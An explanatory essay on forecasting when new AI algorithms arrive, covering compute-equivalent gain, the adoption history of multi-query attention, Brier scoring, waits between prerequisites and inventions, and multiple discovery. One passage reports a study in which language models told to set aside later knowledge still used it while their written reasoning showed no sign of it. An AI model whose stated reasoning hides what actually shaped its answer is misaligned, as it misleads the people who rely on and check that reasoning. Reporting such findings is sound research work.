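# Forecasting When New AI Algorithms Will Arrive

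## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a computation. In artificial intelligence, the word covers the design of a model (its architecture), the procedure that trains it, and the method it uses to produce output. The best-known recent example is the Transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models use. An algorithmic advance is a new method that gives better results from the same computing power and data, or makes new results possible.

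Governments and companies have reasons to want forecasts of such advances. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) begins with the policy problem that export controls can keep advanced chips out of a country but do little to stop people there from finding algorithms that need fewer chips. How much the controls slow a country's AI progress depends partly on when those algorithms arrive.

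### Compute, loss and compute-equivalent gain

Compute is the amount of computing used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Total FLOP measures the work in a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of hardware. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a language model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) needs about 2N FLOP to process one token, which is a word or part of a word. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, therefore needs about a trillion FLOP per token.

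Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. A token given a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69, and one given a probability of 1/100 has a loss of 4.6. A small model with a pretraining loss of 3.8 is about as unsure as someone guessing among 45 equally likely tokens.

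Loss falls along a regular curve as training compute grows, and researchers call the formula for that curve a scaling law. In its simplest form it reads

L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. With b at 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89.

A better algorithm reaches the same loss with less compute. Its compute-equivalent gain, a measure that Davidson and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the ratio

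g = (compute the old method needs) ÷ (compute the new method needs)

at equal performance. Sanderson and colleagues worked out several values from published results. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, let one model converge in about 60% of the usual training steps, a gain of 1.67. The original Transformer matched or beat a translation system that had taken 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and took 3.3 × 10^18 itself, a gain of more than 20. Multiplying actual compute by g gives effective compute, and the scaling law becomes L = a × (gC)^(−b).

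The measure has two weaknesses. For some advances, g changes with the amount of compute, so one number cannot describe them. The measure also misses other kinds of savings, such as shorter training time. In tests by Sanderson and colleagues, FlashAttention, which arranges attention calculations to suit the memory of graphics chips, cut one training run from 484 minutes to 320. Its compute-equivalent gain in that run was 1.00, because the model still needed the same number of steps.

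### Three targets

People who ask when the next algorithm will come may have any of three things in mind.

One possible target for a forecast is the field's overall rate of algorithmic progress, measured by how much less compute is needed each year to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, with very wide uncertainty.

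Another target is the arrival of any advance of a given size, such as a method with a compute-equivalent gain of at least 10 before 2030. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies often find gains of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and once in a while of about 10. A natural tool for this target is the hazard rate, the chance per year that something happens given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate for a tenfold advance were a constant 20% a year, the chance of at least one within three years would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

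The last is the date of one named advance, such as the year leading models start to use a particular kind of attention.

A good forecast of one target can be useless for another. Six advances in a year that each improve efficiency by a factor of 1.2 produce about the same yearly gain as one that improves it by a factor of 3. A forecaster who knows only the yearly rate cannot tell whether it came from many small advances or one large one. The rate can also stay high while nobody discovers anything. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from an older type of network to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both yield larger gains as compute grows, so developers who built bigger models kept gaining efficiency from old ideas. The 88% figure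 is extrapolated from small experiments, but even a much lower share would mean that a smooth trend in efficiency does not imply a steady flow of inventions.

### The dates of multi-query attention

Naming the advance does not settle what its date is. Multi-query attention is a good case, because its history is short and well documented.

Attention is the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the new token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and uses the matches to weight their values. A standard Transformer does this in many parallel "heads", each with its own keys and values. When the model writes text, it must keep all those keys and values in memory and reload them for every new token, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

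In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, dated November 7, 2019, Shazeer proposed that each attention head keep its own queries but all heads share one set of keys and values. This shrinks the memory that keys and values take up by a factor equal to the number of heads. Shazeer tried it on a translation model with 211 million parameters and eight heads. Training time barely changed, going from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds per token, and quality fell very slightly. Generating text became about twelve times faster, going from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token.

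The claim by later writers that multi-query attention did little for small models is true only of training. Sanderson and colleagues measured compute-equivalent gains of 0.67 in a model of about 50 million parameters and 0.93 in one of about 110 million, which would mean the method made training slightly less efficient. The second value is doubtful because the multi-query model reached a lower loss than the standard one in that test, so its gain should be at least 1 by the paper's own formula. Either way, a forecaster who counted only compute-equivalent gains would have seen no advance in 2019, even though Shazeer's small model already generated text twelve times faster.

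The saving became important as models grew. Pope and colleagues calculated that a model with standard attention and more than 500 billion parameters, serving 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens at once, would need 3 terabytes to store keys and values, three times the size of the model itself. Even so, large models all used standard attention at first, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), a report on a family of openly released models.

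Adoption of multi-query attention began in early 2022. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, generated up to millions of candidate programs per problem, and Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, chose multi-query attention to make this more efficient. PaLM followed in April 2022, 29 months after the method was proposed. In May 2023, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, noted that T5 and LLaMA, two widely used model families, still did not use it. They also reported that models they had trained from scratch with multi-query attention suffered frequent spikes in loss and broke down when trained further on tasks with long inputs. As a remedy, they proposed grouped-query attention, in which each small group of heads shares its keys and values. On a large T5 model, it took 0.28 seconds per sample, compared with 0.24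 for multi-query and 1.51 for standard attention, and it recovered most of the quality lost with multi-query attention.

Grouped-query attention, the compromise, spread further than the original multi-query design from 2019. *Llama 2* (July 2023) describes it in Meta's 34- and 70-billion-parameter models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) lists it for all sizes, from 8 to 405 billion parameters. The multi-query design is still used too, since *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a newer attention method that switches into a multi-query mode when the model generates text.

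So multi-query attention arrived in 2019, in 2022, or in 2023 if the later grouped variant counts. Specialists disagree on whether it does. The Falcon report lists Llama 2 among the models that adopted multi-query attention, while Meta's report says the team chose the grouped form. AlphaCode makes the two harder to separate, because its largest model used a grouped arrangement, with 48 query heads and 16 sets of keys and values, more than a year before Ainslie and colleagues named it.

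A forecast therefore has to specify in advance which event it predicts. The proposal date is when someone first describes a method, and the adoption date is when leading systems begin to use it. A question about adoption must also specify which systems, variants and evidence count. Evidence can be hard to get because companies often keep their designs secret. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, compiled 59 records of model releases and marked a design as undisclosed wherever the documents gave too little detail. A method's first documented use gives only the latest possible date for its actual first use.

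### The argument that discoveries are unpredictable

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can forecast a discovery, against Marxists and others who claimed to know where history was heading. Mises Wire lays out his argument in three steps: the growth of knowledge influences history; no rational method can predict the growth of knowledge; therefore no one can predict the course of history. The argument depends on the second step, which Popper thought he could prove. "We cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", he wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Karl Popper, the proof starts from the claim that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Popper then extended this to whole societies.

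Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. The forecaster has now invented the wheel by describing it, so its invention is no longer a future event to predict.

The example works because the prediction contains a full description of the wheel. If the forecaster had said only that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads, that prediction could have been right without describing the wheel. Whether the argument rules out a forecast depends on how much of the discovery the forecast has to describe.

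The argument applies most strongly to the proposal date of a named advance. Nobody in 2018 could have asked when someone would propose multi-query attention without proposing it. But Shazeer's paper derives the memory bottleneck with simple arithmetic and mentions other ways around it, such as shorter sequences or attention to fewer positions. Anyone who had done the same arithmetic a year earlier could have made the less specific prediction that somebody would shrink the keys and values. Once the paper was out, the argument did not apply to the adoption date, because the method was already public.

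It also does not cover forecasts that an advance of a given size will arrive, such as a tenfold gain by 2030, because these do not describe a mechanism.

Popper had a separate objection to forecasts of the overall rate. Science can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and because it follows laws. A trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it, and those can change. Popper did not deny that trends are useful to observe, but a forecast based on one should state its conditions, for example that algorithmic efficiency will keep improving at a given pace if compute keeps growing at a given rate.

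The content of discoveries is also hard to separate from their rate, because one discovery can change the pace of later ones. Older language networks had to process text one token at a time, while the Transformer processes all tokens at once during training, which made far larger training runs practical. A forecaster extending a trend line in 2016 could not have accounted for that. Popper's argument does not rule out forecasts of rates and dates, but it is a reason to give them wide ranges.

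### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of this kind should be a probability, and a single probability can almost never be judged right or wrong. Scoring therefore requires many forecasts and a standard to compare them with.

The usual standard is the base rate, the share of similar cases in which the event happened. If leading models adopted two of every ten attention methods that researchers proposed, 20% is the sensible starting estimate for the next one. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who always answers 20% may be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell a promising method from a hopeless one.

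The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Exaggerating worsens the expected score, because if the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

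Suppose that three forecasters each judge ten newly proposed methods, and that leading models later adopt two of them.

| Forecaster | Probabilities for the two adopted | Probabilities for the eight others | Brier score, all ten | Brier score, the two adopted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% each | 20% each | 0.160 | 0.640 |
| Selective | 70% each | 70% for one, 10% for seven | 0.074 | 0.090 |
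| Enthusiast | 90% each | 90% for three, 10% for five | 0.250 | 0.010 |

The selective forecaster comfortably beats the base rate. The enthusiast predicted both successes but also made three confident false alarms, and so did no better than someone who assigns 50% to everything. If only the two successes were counted, the enthusiast would come out far ahead. Checking a forecasting method only against famous successes therefore doesn't test it. A rule that would have flagged the Transformer in 2017 may also have flagged fifty now-forgotten architectures, and checking it against the Transformer alone wouldn't show that.

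Forecasts of dates can be scored the same way if they are split into yes-or-no questions. For example, a forecaster at the end of 2019 might have given a 10% chance that a model with more than 100 billion parameters would be known to use multi-query attention by the end of 2020, 30% by the end of 2021 and 60% by the end of 2022. The first known case was PaLM in 2022, so the outcomes were 0, 0 and 1, and the score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 3, or 0.087. Forecasts of the overall rate are harder to score because the actual rate is disputed. The estimates that Epoch AI collected, including error bars, range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, and almost any forecast would fall inside that range.

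Outcomes can take years to arrive, so researchers often use a backtest, in which they give a method only the data from before some date and check its forecasts against what followed. Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Li and colleagues separated their data strictly by date, though they were testing a programming system, AlphaCode, rather than a forecasting method. All of AlphaCode's training data had appeared by July 14, 2021. The problems they used for tuning dated from the following ten weeks, and the final test problems were newer still.

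In a backtest of algorithm forecasts, hindsight can also enter through the list of questions. Someone who draws up candidates today will remember what succeeded, so the list has to come from documents of the time and include the failures. Failures are harder to find because papers seldom report them. The Falcon report is an exception, with a section on ideas that were not adopted. One was Amos, a training method from 2022 that had done well on older language models but brought Falcon's developers no improvement, even at small scale. A fair backtest set in 2022 would have to include Amos as well as successes such as multi-query attention.

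## How long inventions wait once their prerequisites exist

Multi-query attention changes one part of the Transformer, so nobody could have used it before the Transformer appeared in 2017. It followed about two years later, in 2019. If most advances come within a few years of becoming possible, a forecaster can watch for the last missing prerequisite and estimate the wait from the date it appears.

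The method begins with a list of an invention's prerequisites: the knowledge, data, hardware and earlier methods without which nobody could have made it work. The forecaster then dates each one. The invention became possible at T, the date of the last prerequisite to arrive. If it actually appeared at A, the wait was

A − T, where T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

and t₁ to tₙ are the dates of the prerequisites.

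The distribution of past waits can be used to forecast new inventions. If F(w) is the share of past inventions that appeared within w years of becoming possible, then a new invention whose last prerequisite arrived in year T has a chance F(y − T) of appearing by year y. This forecast is usable when nearly all waits are short, but it gives little more than an earliest date when they range from one year to a thousand.

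### Potter's survey of 190 inventions

Arguments about how long inventions wait once their prerequisites exist have mostly concerned single cases, such as whether the Romans could have built a steam engine. Brian Potter tried to measure the typical wait in his newsletter, Construction Physics (*How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, May 2026). He asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 how much earlier someone could have made each of 190 major inventions, from a list that runs to about 1970.

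To define "could" strictly, Potter told Claude to assume an inventor with a well-equipped workshop of the period and a team of highly skilled engineers and craftsmen, and to judge whether they could build a working example within five years. The example did not have to be practical or worth buying. The team could invent one simple missing component, such as the mercury vacuum pump of 1865 that helped Edison make a lasting light bulb. It could also learn by trial and error, but it could not make new scientific discoveries, so a team building an electric motor had to wait for Oersted's observation that an electric current creates a magnetic field.

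Claude gave two dates for each invention. The "earliest plausible" date is when the team could have succeeded, under charitable assumptions and with some luck. The "straightforward" date is when several independent teams would probably have come up with the invention.

One of Claude's answers concerned the Fleming valve, a vacuum tube that detected radio signals by letting current through in only one direction. The bulb, filament and battery all existed by 1880. In 1883 Edison noticed a current crossing the empty space inside his lamps, an effect that a team building a detector would have had no reason to look for. Claude therefore put the earliest plausible date between 1883 and 1890. It put the straightforward date in the late 1890s, when several laboratories wanted a better radio detector. Fleming's patent came in 1904, 14 to 21 years after the earliest plausible date and less than ten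 years after the straightforward one.

Claude dated 166 of the 190 inventions. It set aside the other 24, mostly because they were scientific discoveries, like X-rays, or lucky accidents, like Perkin's mauve dye.

Of the 166 inventions, 107 (64%) appeared within 50 years of their earliest plausible date, according to a long extract from Potter's results on the blog (Roughly) Daily. Measured from the straightforward date, 150 (90%) appeared within 50 years, and more than half within 10. But 30 inventions (18%) appeared more than a century after their earliest plausible date, including eight that appeared more than a thousand years after it.

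Several of the longest waits are for medical inventions, including the stethoscope, the hypodermic needle and general anaesthesia. Trial and error is dangerous in medicine. Hanaoka Seishu crippled his mother and blinded his wife while working out the dose for his anaesthetic. Other long waits are for early versions that hardly worked. Claude judged that someone could have made John Loud's 1888 ballpoint pen much earlier, but it wrote badly, and László Bíró didn't produce a useful one until 1938. For a few inventions, such as the safety pin, Potter found no obvious obstacle. They would have been useful earlier, but apparently nobody thought of them.

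Most of the inventions with long waits are also old. All 60 inventions from after 1900 appeared within 50 years of their straightforward date, and 75% appeared within 10. Of the 106 earlier inventions, 90 (85%) appeared within 50 years. Of the 30 inventions that came more than a century after they were plausible, 29 date from before 1900. Electronic inventions had the shortest average wait of any category. The shorter waits for recent and electronic inventions are encouraging for applying the method to AI, although the list stops before most modern AI research began.

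Claude named a missing technology as the bottleneck far more often than a missing scientific idea. The aeroplane, for example, needed a light engine but no new theory of flight. *Ideas Behind Their Time*, a response to Potter on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, dates the first engine with enough power for its weight to about 1880 and the earliest feasible flight to the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew about fifteen years later, in 1903. Forecasters can track improvements in engines more easily than they can anticipate an idea that nobody has had.

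The 90% figure makes the method look better than it is, however, and the 64% figure is closer to what a forecaster would face. Claude's straightforward date is the time by which several teams would probably have succeeded, so it already includes some of the wait. For the Fleming valve, that date fell more than a decade after the last prerequisite. A forecaster in 1883 could have known about Edison's current but not that radio laboratories would want a detector fifteen years later.

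The list also contains only waits that have ended. Suppose ten inventions became possible in 1950, five appeared by 1960, and the other five had still not appeared in 1970. A list made in 1970 would include only the five short waits, and a forecaster who relied on it would expect all ten inventions to arrive quickly.

### Judging with hindsight

Potter looked up individual claims in Claude's answers, such as whether Galvani published his research on electric current in 1791. For 20 inventions, he had Claude find a reliable source for every checkable claim in its answer, then checked those sources himself. About 97% of the claims were accurate, and the errors were small, such as saying something was common by the 1850s instead of the 1860s. Because an answer can get every date right and still omit the most important prerequisite, Potter also checked Claude's reasoning by reading its answers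 on several inventions he knew well, including the Fleming valve and the Wright brothers' aeroplane.

None of this removes the problem that Claude knew when each invention had appeared. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can set such knowledge aside. They gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. Some questions had resolved before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers, and the rest resolved afterwards. They told the models to use only what people knew before January 2023. If the models had managed this, they would have done about equally well on both groups, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores.

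The older questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, did worse at 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions that neither had seen. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet these models had larger gaps than the others.

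These were yes-or-no questions about recent events, and Potter did not ask Claude to forget anything. Still, the result means that a sensible explanation from Claude is weak evidence that the known date did not influence its estimate. Hindsight could bias the estimates in either direction. Knowing that Fleming patented his valve in 1904 might pull them towards that year and make the wait look short. But the valve might also seem obvious to someone who knows how it works, which would make the estimates earlier and the wait look long.

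*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and suggests testing whether it can arrive at later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Carlson's photocopying patent of 1942. Success would be good evidence that the necessary knowledge existed by 1930, provided the model had never read about these inventions. But later knowledge is hard to keep out of the training text. The team avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (Varnum et al., 2026) explains, these can insert present-day facts into old documents. Even so, talkie could name the US president in 1936 and some of the laws he signed.

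Failure would be harder to interpret. In a smaller project of this kind, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that later led to quantum mechanics and relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on these experiments (张, 2026). The physicists who succeeded had much the same observations, so the model probably failed more because it was weak than because a prerequisite was missing.

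### Old algorithms and new datasets

The best-known comparison of this kind for AI is much smaller. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), Alexander Wissner-Gross looked at how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each of six celebrated successes. The table gives these ages in years, based on his descriptions.

| Success | Algorithm | Age | Dataset | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
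| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and elsewhere | 1 |
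| GoogLeNet classifies objects almost as well as people, 2014 | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 |
| DeepMind's software matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of more than 50 Atari games | 2 |
| **Mean** | | **18.2** | | **2.7** |

Wissner-Gross inferred that a lack of data may have been what limited progress. On this view, the algorithms behind many breakthroughs are already published, and the breakthroughs come once a good dataset is available. If so, a forecaster should watch for new datasets and expect a breakthrough within a few years of each important one.

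The dataset was newer than the algorithm in all six cases, as the theory requires, but the size of the difference depends on how one counts. Wissner-Gross dates ImageNet from its first release but Watson's documents from their latest update, which makes them only one year old, although Wikipedia had existed for a decade. The algorithms' ages are more doubtful. Wissner-Gross describes five of the six systems as using "a variant of" the old algorithm. If researchers devised each variant in the year of the success, the algorithms' ages become 0, 14, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean of 2.3 years is slightly lower than the datasets' mean.

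The older dates may be right for some of the six algorithms, if the variants were minor and the central idea was decades old, but this has to be argued for each algorithm because it can't be determined from the ages alone. The newest ingredient also isn't necessarily the one that caused the delay. For example, NegaScout, the method in Deep Blue, searches through possible future moves and can run without any recorded games.

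The cases are also all successes, so they don't show how many promising datasets led nowhere. The comparison leaves out compute, which may have held back both the algorithms and the use of large datasets.

Later events provide a partial test of Wissner-Gross's suggestion that, given the right data, the algorithms and hardware of the time might be enough for machines to pass standardised examinations or write long compositions within a few years. Machines now do both, but nearly all of them use the Transformer, which appeared the year after his essay. The Transformer's early gains in translation also came without new data. Modern language models clearly needed data, but they also needed at least one algorithm that had not been published when he wrote.

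### What would show that an invention could not have come earlier

Both comparisons depend on someone's judgment of which prerequisites mattered. *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, a post on Jason Crawford's blog, The Roots of Progress, proposes a standard for such claims. To show that an invention had to wait for a particular technology, Crawford looks for strong demand and for earlier attempts, including some that worked and were fairly well known. Those attempts should have fallen measurably short in a way that mattered, and the new technology should have fixed that shortcoming.

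Crawford's model case is the electronic computer. Armies badly needed fast calculation during the Second World War, and engineers had already built computing machines. The Harvard Mark I used electromechanical switches and was probably not much faster than a person with a mechanical calculator. ENIAC, completed in 1945, used more than 17,000 vacuum tubes and could multiply over 2,000 times as fast as the Mark I. Crawford concludes that a practical computer could not have existed before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907.

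Even in this strong case, the earliest date comes 38 years before the invention. Crawford thinks the computer may also have needed the more reliable tubes of later decades, which would shorten the real wait. He is less sure of this because he knows of no one who tried and failed to build an electronic computer with the early tubes. Without failed attempts, it is hard to tell a missing prerequisite from a lack of effort.

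Showing that an invention could have come much earlier requires checking every part, material and manufacturing process. Crawford originally described the first forerunner of the bicycle as wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies. Nick Szabo then pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, which were much newer. Overlooking one such part can make a wait of decades look like one of centuries. Some of the eight waits of a thousand years in Potter's survey may also turn out to be shorter, since Claude analysed each invention only briefly.

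Crawford and Potter also date inventions differently. Potter used the first working example, while Crawford uses the point when an invention became practical enough to use. This changes the ballpoint pen's date by 50 years. There is a similar choice between dating an algorithm by when it was proposed and by when it was adopted.

In a later Roots of Progress essay, *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Crawford measures the wait only from the point when an invention is technically possible and someone would pay for it. He then treats invention as a random process that goes faster with more researchers, better communication and larger rewards, and slower when society disapproves. On this view, long waits in earlier centuries need no special explanation. A reader objected in the comments that social conditions can explain any delay, which makes the model hard to prove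 wrong. A model that fits every past wait can't forecast dates until someone measures those conditions in advance and estimates how much each one speeds up or slows down invention.

### When the parts exist but nobody combines them

The maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and led to the laser, shows that a complete list of an invention's parts can still give a misleading date for its arrival. It combined stimulated emission, in which radiation makes an excited atom or molecule give off more radiation of the same kind, with a feedback oscillator, which keeps itself running by sending part of its output back to its input. When Charles Townes thought of combining them in 1951, physicists had known about stimulated emission for more than 30 years, and engineers knew feedback oscillators well.

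The historian Joan Bromberg, whom Potter quotes, attributes the delay to American physicists and engineers being "not yet sufficiently acquainted with each other's territory" to put the ideas together naturally. The wait is short if that acquaintance counts as another prerequisite, but hardly anyone in 1930 would have known to list it, and nobody could have looked up when it would arrive.

Even people who know all the parts face a large search. Potter (2026), in *Technology as a Search Problem*, cites a rough calculation by the economist Matt Clancy, who started from Wikipedia's list of 272 named equations. If an invention can either use or ignore each equation, there are 2²⁷² possible combinations, more than common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Information makes the search manageable, because each fact that rules out half of the remaining options halves the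 remaining work. Would-be aviators in the 19th century knew they needed wings, a source of thrust and a means of control, but they still had to try many arrangements that failed. Potter credits much of the Wright brothers' success to their skill at learning from tests.

This suggests waits in AI should be shorter than in most other fields. A researcher can test a change to a small language model in hours or days, and many people who work on one part of the system know the others well. Multi-query attention fits that expectation, but it was a small change to a design that specialists were already studying closely. An advance that joins AI to a distant field could wait as the maser did.

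### From waits to a forecast

An advance has almost no chance of appearing before its last prerequisite does. After that, the chance that it has appeared rises at a rate forecasters can roughly estimate from past waits. If 75% of inventions appear within ten years, as Potter's did after 1900 when measured from the straightforward date, a constant hazard rate would be about 13% a year, because 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.25. At that rate, about half of the inventions would appear within five years.

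But a constant rate overestimates how quickly the slow inventions appear. Slightly more than half of the inventions in Potter's survey appeared within ten years of the straightforward date. If half of the remainder had appeared in each later decade, about 97% would have appeared within 50 years, but only 90% did. An invention still missing after ten years is more likely to be hard, or to lack a prerequisite that nobody has noticed. Forecasters should therefore lower the yearly chance as the wait grows.

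The starting date needs a range as well. For a new way to shrink the memory that attention uses, a forecaster could count from the publication of the Transformer with some confidence. For a broader goal, such as a model that keeps learning after training ends, specialists may disagree about whether all the prerequisites exist yet. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance that they all exist, and a 75% chance of success within ten years if they do, should put 45% on that outcome, plus something for the chance that a missing prerequisite arrives in time.

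Claude's straightforward dates also assume that several teams would have converged on most inventions by those dates. Historians can check this assumption more directly, because if it is true, the historical record should contain many cases in which two or more teams converged on the same invention.

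## How often discoveries are made independently, and what that says about timing

Many discoveries have been made independently by more than one person. Thomas Edison and the English chemist Joseph Swan both patented incandescent lamps in 1879. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray brought rival telephone applications to the US Patent Office on the same day. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton gives both examples in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* (2018), but he thinks such coincidences are weak evidence about timing.

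Sociologists call a discovery a multiple if two or more people or teams make it independently, and a singleton if only one does.

### The case that discoveries are inevitable

Two inventors who work apart have different talents, habits and luck, but they share the knowledge, materials and demand of their time. If both make the same invention in the same year, those shared conditions are the most likely explanation for the date. A forecaster who could observe the conditions might predict the date without knowing who the inventor would be. By the same reasoning, the electric lamp would have arrived in about 1879 even if Edison had died in childhood.

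William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas made the argument famous in 1922 with "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed almost 150 multiples. Ogburn concluded that inventions are inevitable. In *Social Change* (1924), an analysis of Ogburn's theory, the psychologist Floyd Allport summarised the reasoning that human biology changes far more slowly than culture and so cannot drive cultural change. In this account, culture supplies the materials and ideas that inventors use, and once it supplies enough of them, the invention is bound to follow.

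The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, using a collection of 264 multiples. He proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that singletons need special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, most singletons are multiples that somebody cut short by publishing first. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton found support in scientists' anxiety about priority, since people who rush to publish evidently expect a rival to succeed soon. Unpublished work is better evidence, such as the many discoveries by Henry Cavendish that remained unknown even after his death and that other scientists made again.

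*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton calling this hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". The hypothesis is weak because no number of singletons could refute it. A believer can explain any singleton as a discovery that others would have made if someone had not published it first.

Two years later, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) was more careful about timing. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when both the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and many investigators have turned to the problem. He also noted that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. Nobody knows how many scientists, of what ability, must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. If a funder tries to avoid duplication by paying only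 one team per problem, a discovery that looked inevitable may not come for many years.

Merton also accounted for genius, suggesting that a great scientist makes discoveries that many lesser scientists would eventually have made between them. If so, a great scientist's early death would delay those discoveries but not prevent them. Forecasting their dates would still require knowing how long the delay would be.

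### Chance as a rival explanation

Simonton argues that many entries on the lists are not true multiples, because some were not independent and others were not the same discovery. Chester Moore Hall devised a lens without colour distortion in about 1728 and kept it secret. John Dollond patented the same device in 1758, after learning indirectly of Hall's idea. Newton's calculus was not the same as Leibniz's, and was so much clumsier that it held back English mathematics for more than a century.

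How much this matters depends on what a forecaster wants to predict. Newton's and Leibniz's versions of calculus would both have matched a forecast of a general method for calculating rates of change, but only Leibniz's would have matched a forecast of the notation that students now use.

Simonton's main objection concerns the number of discoverers. If conditions made discoveries inevitable, he argues, most should have many independent discoverers. In fact, discoveries with exactly two outnumber those with three or more, and singletons outnumber all multiples. He finds that the frequencies closely follow the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens when it has many opportunities and a small chance at each. If a possible discovery attracts λ independent successes on average, the chance that people make it exactly k times is

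P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1).

Suppose 1,000 discoveries are possible and scientists make 1,000 successful attempts, each hitting one of those discoveries at random. That is an average of one successful attempt per possible discovery. The table compares this case with one in which scientists make 5,000 successful attempts.

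| How often scientists make the discovery | Average of 1 | Average of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 1% |
| Once | 37% | 3% |
| Twice | 18% | 8% |
| Three times | 6% | 14% |
| Four times or more | 2% | 73% |

If possible discoveries average one discoverer each, chance alone makes 26% of them multiples, found independently by two or more people. That is 42% of the discoveries that anyone makes, enough for a historian to compile a long list. Yet 37% of possible discoveries are never made, and they differ from the rest only by chance. If the average is five, almost every possible discovery is made, but most have at least four discoverers, which does not match the historical lists.

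The 37% is an illustration, not an estimate. Nobody can count discoveries that were never made, and different models of chance can predict the same numbers of singletons and multiples but different numbers of missed discoveries.

Simonton's objection also has a gap, because it works only if scientists keep looking after someone has succeeded. Most stop once they hear the news. Suppose that the chance that another team makes the discovery is h per year, and that news of the first success takes d years to reach the others. The chance of a multiple is then

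1 − (1 − h)^d

If h is 50% and news takes a month to spread, only 6% of such discoveries become multiples, even though almost all of them would have arrived within five years without the first discoverer. If h is 2.5% and news takes 27 years, about half become multiples. The number of multiples is therefore poor evidence that discoveries were inevitable unless we also know how fast news travelled.

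Simonton attributes the fall in the average gap between independent discoveries, from about 86 years in the 16th century to about 2 years in the 20th, to faster communication. Part of the fall may come from when historians compiled their lists, since a list made in the 20th century could not include an 86-year gap that began in 1950.

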